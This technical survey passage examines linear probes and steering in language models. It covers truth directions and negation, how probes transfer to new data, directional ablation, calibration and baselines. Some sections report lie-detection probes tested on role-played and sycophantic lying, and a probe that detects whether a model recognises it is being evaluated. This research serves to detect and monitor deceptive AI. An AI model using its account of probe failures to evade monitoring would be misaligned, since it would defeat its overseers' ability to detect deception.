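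Probes moved in this way kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe, while the difference of means kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect. The probe kept a larger share in 11 of 12 cases. But losses look small when AUROC is near its ceiling. Measured by signal-to-noise ratio, the probes kept 65% to 79%, and still kept a larger share than the difference of means in 9 of the 12 cases.

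### Three probes, three directions

If several methods found nearly the same direction, that would be some evidence that the direction reflects the network rather than the method. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found largely different directions. They gave Llama-3.1-8B two conflicting instructions, one from the developer's system prompt and one from the user. For instance, the system prompt might ask for plain English and the user for JSON. They then trained probes on the hidden state just before the response to predict which instruction the model would follow.

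At its best layer, the difference of means had a balanced accuracy of 0.81, logistic regression 0.92 and LDA 0.97. These accuracies should be compared with a baseline because some conflicts nearly always end the same way. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of wording and which side gave which instruction reached 0.80. LDA exceeded this baseline by 17 percentage points and the difference of means by about 1.

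The directions had little in common. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine was 0.02 between the difference of means and LDA, 0.07 between the difference of means and logistic regression, and 0.30 between LDA and logistic regression. Even a cosine of 0.30 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. For comparison, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012. The three pairs ranked in the same order in Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, with cosines from 0.03 to 0.37.

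Nearly perpendicular directions can carry much of the same information. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 10,000 and 1 within each class, and the class means differ by $\delta = (100, 1)$, which is one standard deviation in each coordinate. The LDA direction is $(0.01, 1)$, and its cosine with $\delta$ is only 0.02. But projecting onto $\delta$ gives an AUROC of 0.76, projecting onto the LDA direction gives 0.84, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.71 within each class.

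The cosine is so small because it gives the first coordinate enormous weight based only on its scale. Whitening the data would remove the disagreement. Comparing two probes by the correlation between their scores on held-out data is therefore more informative than comparing them by the angle between their weights. Estimation error may also have lowered the cosines in Llama. Balp-Straffon and colleagues added only $10^{-6}$ to the diagonal of the covariance before inverting it, which would do little to limit the influence of poorly estimated directions.

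The most accurate probe again gave a poor direction for steering. On four of the conflicts, the model followed the system prompt in 13.2% of its coherent responses without steering. Steering along the LDA direction, which separated the outcomes best, raised this only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also trained a separate logistic probe for each conflict and averaged the four directions. Steering along this average raised the rate to 53.0%. With somewhat weaker steering, the average direction reached 39.5%, while the individual directions reached only 11% to 26%.

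Even a single method can find several directions that work for the same property. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) computed differences of means for 36 behaviours of a Llama-2 chat model, using seven kinds of prompt. Different prompts gave clearly different directions for the same behaviour, but they steered the model about equally well. So it may be wrong to speak of "the" direction for a property, even when steering along one direction works. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose two classes were well separated along the difference of means.

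### What successful steering leaves open

Steering is stronger evidence than a probe's score that a direction can affect the output, but it is weak evidence that the network normally stores the property where the steering is applied. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the second point on an earlier method for making a language model more truthful. That method uses probes to pick the 16 most informative of the model's 1,024 attention heads and shifts their outputs along the difference of means.

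With the original shifts, which were computed from class means, the 16 selected heads worked much better than random sets of 16. But when Wang and Veitch trained the edits directly to make the answers truthful, the edits worked about as well at random heads as at the selected ones, and nearly as well as training across all heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five where a trained edit did just as well, though none of the five had a high probing accuracy.

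A trained edit can evidently add a useful signal at many places in the network, whether or not the network uses those places for truthfulness. A fixed shift along a probe's direction leaves far less to tune, so its success is harder to dismiss, but it still shows only that later layers respond to the shift.

### Deleting a direction

To find out whether the network needs a property, researchers often delete the probe's direction instead of adding to it. With $w$ scaled to length 1, they replace each hidden state with

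$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w$$

and measure how much worse the network performs. They take a large drop as evidence that the network needs the property, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the property from the layer.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) checks this assumption by fitting a new probe to the edited hidden states. The experiments use small networks of several designs, trained on three tasks: tracking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones (parity), combining permutations of three objects, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After one deletion, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's in 58 of 60 networks. On the bracket task, a transformer's probe scored 1.000 both before and after the deletion.

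Suppose a network stores a label $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and a probe uses only the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the label from the second. If the later layers use only the first coordinate, the network fails even though the label is still there. If they use only the second, its output doesn't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network never needed the label.

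Because filters differ from patterns, deleting a probe's direction $w$ usually leaves information that another linear probe can use. By the theorem behind LEACE, linear probes fail completely only when the class means are equal. Deleting $w$ makes them equal only if $w$ is parallel to the difference of means $\delta$, and a good filter usually isn't. In the example with two correlated coordinates, deleting the LDA direction leaves the means unequal, and a new probe has an AUROC of 0.75. Deleting $\delta$ instead would lower it to 0.5.

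*Refit the Probe* instead repeatedly removes the probe's direction and refits the probe, stopping when a new probe does no better than chance or after 100 directions. It then deletes all of these directions in the running network. Deleting that many directions could harm any network, so the paper compares the result with that of deleting the same number of random directions. The drops below are shares of the network's above-chance accuracy.

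On the parity and permutation tasks, deleting a single direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Those near-zero drops were misleading, because deleting the whole set reduced accuracy by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network design, while deleting random sets reduced it by at most 4%. On the bracket task, the procedure removed 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions, and random deletions of that size were destructive too. Deleting only 32 directions reduced the transformer's accuracy by 83%, compared with 4% for random ones.

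The remaining combination, Mamba (an alternative to the transformer) on parity, lost 46% on average, with large differences between training runs. In one run, 23 deletions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, close to the 50% expected by chance, but the network still solved the task. The network either did not need the property at that layer or stored it in a form that linear probes can't read.

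This test can also overstate how much a network relies on a property. With two classes, removing one well-chosen direction is enough to make the class means equal, so a set of 70 or 100 probe directions may contain other information that the network uses. Random sets of the same size control for the number of directions but not for the information in them. In larger pretrained networks, the procedure usually reached its limit before the probes' accuracy fell to chance, so the deletion was incomplete.

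Deleting a single direction can also have little effect because the activations barely vary along it. Researchers often rescale each coordinate to a variance of 1 before fitting a logistic probe. Converting the weights back to the original scale divides them by the standard deviations, so coordinates that barely vary get large weights. LDA's $\Sigma^{-1}$ has a similar effect. In a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned on parity, the hidden states varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Deleting that direction lowered performance by 0.02%, while deleting a set of 256 directions lowered it by 89%.

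Deleting a probe's direction did the most damage at a different layer from the one where the probe was most accurate. In Pythia-160M, a pretrained transformer fine-tuned on the bracket task, probe accuracy peaked at layer 11, but deletion did the most damage at layer 7, where it lowered performance by 30 percentage points. In the pretrained Mamba model, probe accuracy peaked at layer 23, where deletion lowered performance by less than one point, and deletion did the most damage at layer 19. A researcher who probed every layer but intervened only at the best one would have concluded that Mamba hardly depends on the direction.

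## When does a probe's score carry over to other data?

Held-out examples usually share their source and template with the fitting set, so a probe can score well on them by using a feature that merely accompanies the concept, as the city statements showed. If the true statements in a dataset are also the likelier-sounding ones, a probe for likelihood gets the same held-out score as a probe for truth. Distinguishing the two requires data in which some true statements sound unlikely or some false ones sound likely.

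Lie-detection probes often fail to carry over to other data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests eight existing probes on language models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes do not reliably flag the characters' falsehoods, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers follow the same persona prompt. The paper also introduces three datasets in which truth is anti-correlated with a feature that normally accompanies it. These show that many of the probes track features such as whether the response complied with the instructions or how likely it was.

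*Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a probe may read a related feature instead of the intended one and still reduce uncertainty about the intended one. Such a probe is useful only on data where the two features are correlated.

### Negation and the truth plane

Negation is the best-studied case in which a correlation in a probe's training data fails to hold in other data. Levinstein and Herrmann, whom *Representation in large language models* quotes, found that truth probes did badly on negated statements even after training on the positive versions of those statements and on other negated statements. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data.

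Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered a more specific explanation. They recorded the hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at layer 12 for statements on six topics, together with a negated version of each statement. They approximated each hidden state as

$$h \approx \mu + t\,\theta_G + t\,n\,\theta_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average for statements with the same topic and polarity, $t$ is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and $n$ is $+1$ for affirmative statements and $-1$ for negated ones. The vector $\theta_G$ is a general truth direction. The effect of the vector $\theta_P$ depends on polarity: moving along it leads towards the true statements if they are affirmative, but towards the false ones if they are negated.

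The product $tn$ is $+1$ both for "Paris is in France", which is true and affirmative, and for "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. So $\theta_P$ separates statements that pair a city with its own country from statements that don't. This fits Marks and Tegmark's suggestion that a hidden state may encode a close association.

The model also explains when a probe ranks negated statements in reverse. Among affirmative statements, the true and false means differ by $2(\theta_G + \theta_P)$, and among negated ones by $2(\theta_G - \theta_P)$. If a difference-of-means probe fitted to affirmative statements scores negated ones along $\theta_G + \theta_P$, the average true score exceeds the average false score by

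$$2(\theta_G+\theta_P)^\top(\theta_G-\theta_P) = 2\big(\lVert\theta_G\rVert^2 - \lVert\theta_P\rVert^2\big).$$

The probe carries over to negated statements if $\theta_G$ is longer than $\theta_P$. If $\theta_P$ is longer, the probe ranks them in reverse, and if the lengths are equal, it is useless on them.

Measurements in Llama-3.1-8B, which is closely related to the model Bürger and colleagues studied, fit this account. At layer 7, Poulis and colleagues found that the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in the middle layers the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one. They conclude that the two-dimensional arrangement is a transitional stage in the model's processing. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) found the same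 reversal in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative facts had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones, while a general direction reached 0.954 on the negated ones.

Bürger and colleagues counted the dimensions by averaging the centred hidden states of true and false statements separately in each dataset, then applying PCA to the averages. Two components explained more than 60% of the variance in these averages, and adding German translations or statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a prominent third. The same two components account for only about 10% of the variance in the raw hidden states. After the researchers removed the plane spanned by these components, true and false city statements were still linearly separable, but the separating direction did not work on other topics. A probe fitted to one topic can therefore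 mix a general truth direction with a feature that tracks truth only in that topic.

Bürger and colleagues' probe uses the score along $\theta_G$ and a second score that separates affirmative from negated statements. On topics left out of the fitting, it was about as accurate as ordinary logistic regression (93.9% compared with 94.6%). But on 104 replies from role-played scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem, their probe was 93.8% accurate, the difference of means 90.5% and logistic regression 79%.

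### How general are truth directions?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that failures on negation come from the language model more than from the probe. They fitted probes to affirmative statements on each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on none in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe barely better than chance would pass. They also used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two truth directions about equally strong, so a later layer might have given a different count.

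Two larger comparisons seem to contradict each other. In the first, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven question-answering datasets to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions but mostly failed to transfer between factual questions, biology and mathematics. A probe trained on six of the datasets did not work well on the seventh.

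Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. In Llama-3.3-70B, they found that probes transferred well among five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The same probes had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted true statements as the lies because those statements violated the request. A perfect probe for literal truth would score 0 on that second dataset, so a low score there partly depends on how one defines honesty. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each.

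The joint-training results for Llama-3.3-70B are compatible with the negative result of Azizian and colleagues, which came from testing a probe on a task it was not trained on. The joint probe was trained on examples of every kind of data used to test it. Azizian and colleagues also found that a probe trained on all seven of their tasks performed nearly as well as the task-specific probes.

A successful joint probe also doesn't show that the model has one general representation of truth. If two tasks have separate truth features in perpendicular directions, the sum of those directions can classify both. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up the weights of seven separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the data. Ying and colleagues consider this explanation for their general direction too, because steering Llama-3.1-8B along it slightly reduced the model's preference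 for correct answers over incorrect ones, while steering along most domain-specific directions slightly increased it.

Probes also transfer less well between statements that require different kinds of processing. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. On these, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57, while one trained on the longer lists had 0.82, so the representations contained the information, but along a different direction. Even putting "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements made the new probe directions almost perpendicular to the old ones in many layers.

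Other changes to the input have similar effects. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that representations of truthfulness degrade when the input's presentation changes superficially, across several probing methods and model families. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared the difference between hidden states for true and false statements with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. The two difference vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and became more similar in the middle layers.

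### Why LDA may transfer badly

The most accurate probe on the original data can be among the worst on new data. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a 2024 post, compared eight probing methods on 18 datasets using Llama-2-13b-chat. LDA was more accurate than the difference of means on the dataset it was fitted to but less accurate on the others. The probe that transferred best, a difference of means, recovered on average 92.8% of the accuracy of the best probe trained directly on each dataset. However, even guessing can score high on this measure. If the best probe reaches 60% accuracy on a yes/no dataset, guessing would recover 83% of that accuracy.

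In the earlier example with two correlated coordinates, LDA had an AUROC of 0.99 and the difference of means had 0.92. Suppose a new dataset has the same class means but a correlation of −0.8 instead of 0.8. Subtracting the second coordinate now adds noise instead of cancelling it. The variance of the LDA score $h_1 - 0.8h_2$ rises from 0.36 to 2.92, and its AUROC falls to 0.80. The difference of means doesn't use the second coordinate, so its AUROC stays at 0.92.

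In the post's experiments, estimation error is another likely cause, because each probe had only 400 training examples and thousands of weights.

### Comparing two probes on the new data

Researchers often compare a probe from one dataset with a probe from another by the cosine of the angle between their weights. Azizian and colleagues found that this cosine had a correlation of only 0.59 with how well probes transferred. Mahalanobis cosine similarity (MCS) is a better measure. Let $w$ be the old probe, $w_*$ a reference probe fitted to the new data, and $\Sigma_h$ the covariance of all the new hidden states, regardless of class. Then

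$$\text{MCS}(w, w_*) = \frac{w^\top \Sigma_h\, w_*}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_h\, w}\,\sqrt{w_*^\top \Sigma_h\, w_*}}.$$

The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the new data, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so MCS is the correlation between the two scores. The example of nearly perpendicular probes showed that this correlation is more informative than the angle between the weights. Replacing $\Sigma_h$ with the identity matrix gives the ordinary cosine.

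Ying and colleagues noticed that a linear function of MCS accounted for 98% of the variation in the old probe's AUROC on the new data ($R^2 = 0.98$). Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested this more widely and explained it. They used three language models, four layers of the largest one, and 24 datasets on truthfulness, the gender of authors or people mentioned, and standard language tasks. $R^2$ was at least 0.93 in every condition, compared with 0.06 to 0.72 for the ordinary cosine.

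The correlations between coordinates are essential. On the standard language tasks, discarding them by keeping only the diagonal of $\Sigma_h$ lowered $R^2$ from 0.936 to 0.002.

### Why the relation is almost linear

The explanation assumes that the two classes are equally common in the new data, that the old probe's scores are Gaussian within each class, and that the reference is the LDA direction for the new data, $w_* = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$.

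Let $s$ be the old probe's signal-to-noise ratio on the new data, and let $\Delta$ be the Mahalanobis distance between the new class means, which is the highest ratio any linear probe can reach. With equally common classes, $\Sigma_h = \Sigma + \tfrac14\delta\delta^\top$. Writing $v = w^\top\Sigma w$, so that $w^\top\delta = s\sqrt v$, the three products in the definition of MCS become

$$w^\top\Sigma_h w_* = s\sqrt v\,\big(1+\tfrac14\Delta^2\big), \qquad w^\top\Sigma_h w = v\big(1+\tfrac14 s^2\big),$$

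$$w_*^\top\Sigma_h w_* = \Delta^2\big(1+\tfrac14\Delta^2\big).$$

Inserting them gives

$$\text{MCS} = \frac{s}{\Delta}\sqrt{\frac{1+\Delta^2/4}{1+s^2/4}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}} \quad\text{as } \Delta \to \infty.$$

The AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt2)$, as before. Both quantities rise steeply while $s$ is small and level off as it grows, so plotting one against the other gives a nearly straight line. The table shows this for a large $\Delta$. The last column gives the straight line through the centre of the curve, with slope $1/\sqrt\pi \approx 0.564$.

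| Signal-to-noise ratio $s$ | MCS | AUROC | $0.5 + 0.564 \times \text{MCS}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The relation has to bend at the end because AUROC can't exceed 1, while the line would reach 1.06 at an MCS of 1.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte also checked whether the scores were normal within each class. Skewness, which measures lopsidedness and is 0 for a normal distribution, was within 0.5 of zero in 73% of cases. Kurtosis was within 1 of its value for a normal distribution in 79%. The largest departures from normality came mostly from the dataset in which the model lies to agree with the user. In simulations, however, the relation stayed almost linear even when the scores were clearly non-Gaussian.

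### What breaks the relation

Replacing $\Sigma_h$ with the within-class covariance $\Sigma$ removes one of the two bends. MCS then equals $s/\Delta$ exactly, and plotting AUROC against MCS gives an S-shaped curve. In the main experiment, $R^2$ fell from 0.98 to 0.83.

The relation also weakens, to an $R^2$ of 0.79, if the reference is a difference of means, because the derivation assumes that $w_*$ is the best linear probe for the new data. Logistic probes, which the researchers used as references in their main experiments, are close enough to the best probe for the relation to hold, and LDA references gave similar results.

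When classes are weakly separated, each dataset has its own line relating MCS to AUROC. The best linear probe has an MCS of 1 with itself, but its AUROC is 0.76 if $\Delta = 1$ and 0.92 if $\Delta = 2$. In simulations with distances from 0.1 to 2, a single line fitted to all the datasets had an $R^2$ of only 0.67.

Class imbalance also changes the slope, because the factor $\tfrac14$ becomes $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of positive examples. An old probe with a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 and a large $\Delta$ has an AUROC of 0.92 whatever the class frequencies, but its MCS is 0.71 with balanced classes and about 0.20 when 1% of the examples are positive. Someone monitoring for rare events could easily mistake the lower MCS for a failure to transfer. In simulations with positive shares from 50% down to 0.4%, $R^2$ was 0.84.

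### The need for labels

The method requires labelled examples from the new distribution to fit the reference probe. With those labels, a researcher can also compute the old probe's AUROC directly.

The two calculations are more similar than they look. The estimated distances $\Delta$ in the experiments ranged from 22 to more than 2,700. These large values probably result from overfitting, since each reference probe was fitted on at most about 2,000 examples in 3,584 to 8,192 dimensions. A probe that separates its fitting set so completely gives nearly the same score to every example of a class. Its score is then practically the label, so MCS is practically the correlation between the old probe's score and the labels.

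The relation is therefore more useful for explaining why ordinary cosines mislead than for reducing the need for labels. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest that future work could find the reference direction without labels. Computing the covariance $\Sigma_h$ doesn't require labels, because its definition doesn't use class.

### Reliable ranking, unreliable probabilities

A probe can keep its AUROC on new data and still give badly wrong probabilities. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and adding a constant to every score or multiplying them all by a positive number preserves that order but changes the probabilities.

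Suppose an LDA probe's scores are correct log-odds on its original data, with class means of 8 and −8 and a standard deviation of 4 within each class. On new data, the standard deviation is still 4 but the means are 10 and 2, so the gap between them has halved and their midpoint has moved from 0 to 6. The AUROC is still fairly high, at 0.92. But 69% of the negative examples now score above 0, so the probe gives them a probability of more than one half of being positive.

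For normal scores with equal variance $\tau^2$ and equally common classes, the correct log-odds on the new data are

$$\frac{m_1 - m_0}{\tau^2}\left(s(h) - \frac{m_1+m_0}{2}\right),$$

where $s(h)$ is the probe's score and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are its new class means. In the example this is $0.5\,(s(h) - 6)$. A score of 6 should mean even odds, but the probe converts it into a probability of 99.8%. A change in the class frequencies would add another constant. With some labelled examples from the new data, one can re-estimate the slope and the constant by fitting a logistic regression to the score alone, a method called Platt scaling.

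Gaussian probes are especially prone to overconfidence because they derive the size of the log-odds from the estimated covariance. LDA's log-odds in favour of the correct class average $\Delta^2/2$ on the data it was fitted to. The smallest $\Delta$ estimated in the MCS experiments was 22, which gives average log-odds of about 250. No dataset of a few thousand examples could justify that much confidence. The estimate comes from noise in the sample, but the probe applies the same formula to new examples.

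QDA can be worse because its log-odds contain squared terms. In the earlier example of two classes with mean 0 and variances 1 and 9, a point at $h = 10$ has log-odds of about 43 in favour of the wider class, although it lies more than three standard deviations from that class's mean. Bayes' rule only compares the two classes with each other, so the probe can give one of them a probability near 1 even when the point fits neither. Checking the Mahalanobis distances separately would flag such a point.

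The closest direct evidence comes from other kinds of probe. Bao and colleagues trained logistic, mass-mean, MLP and support-vector probes on simple factual statements and tested them on question answering and summaries. In several cases, adding worked examples to the prompt improved a probe's ranking but worsened its calibration, which they attributed to overconfidence.

Their support-vector probe, a linear probe with Platt scaling, was the best calibrated on question answering. It still accepted 80% of Llama-3.1-8B's sampled answers to trivia questions, giving them a probability above one half, when only 55% were correct. Of the accepted answers, 64% were correct, and the published figures imply that about 20% of the rejected ones were too. The probe therefore did distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but its threshold was too lenient for this data. They had fitted the Platt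 scaling to the factual statements, so it couldn't correct for a shift that appears only in the new data.

### Baselines

A probe's score also needs to be compared with what a classifier could achieve without the representation of interest. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) used a difference-of-means probe to tell whether a prompt to Llama-3.3-70B came from a test or from real use, with an AUROC of 0.816. Classifying by prompt length alone gave 0.584, by the number of special characters 0.598, and by a random direction in the same layer 0.517.

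These baselines show that the probe does more than measure length or count symbols. They don't rule out other surface clues, and the paper reports that prompts classified as tests often contained more structured or formatted text. A classifier trained on all the words and formatting would be a stronger baseline. To compare transfer, it should be trained on the old data and tested on the new data, just as the probe is.

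Choosing the best layer also inflates a score. Nguyen and colleagues chose their probe's layer from 80 by its AUROC on the same dataset they report, while the random direction had no such advantage. Vicidomini measured the effect on 45 pairs of true and false statements by randomly swapping the labels within pairs and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. With these random labels, the best layer's AUROC averaged 0.588 and exceeded 0.664 in 5% of runs, compared with 0.938 for the real labels.

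A probe on an untrained network tests whether the score depends on anything the model has learned. Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The AUROCs were 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. With about 50 test statements, 0.58 is well within sampling error of chance. This is good evidence that training produced the features the probes use, but it can't show that those features represent truth, because a model also learns during training which words tend to occur together.

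The embedding layer provides another check, because the model has not yet combined any words there. Vicidomini ended every statement with a full stop and read the hidden state at that token, so the true and false versions were identical at this layer and the AUROC was exactly 0.5. Without the full stop, the last token was the answer itself, and the average AUROC across six models was 0.534. The effect was larger in later layers, where removing the full stop shrank a full linear probe's average advantage over a single direction from 0.094 to 0.016. This would have made truth look almost one-dimensional, even though the change came largely from the identity of the final word.
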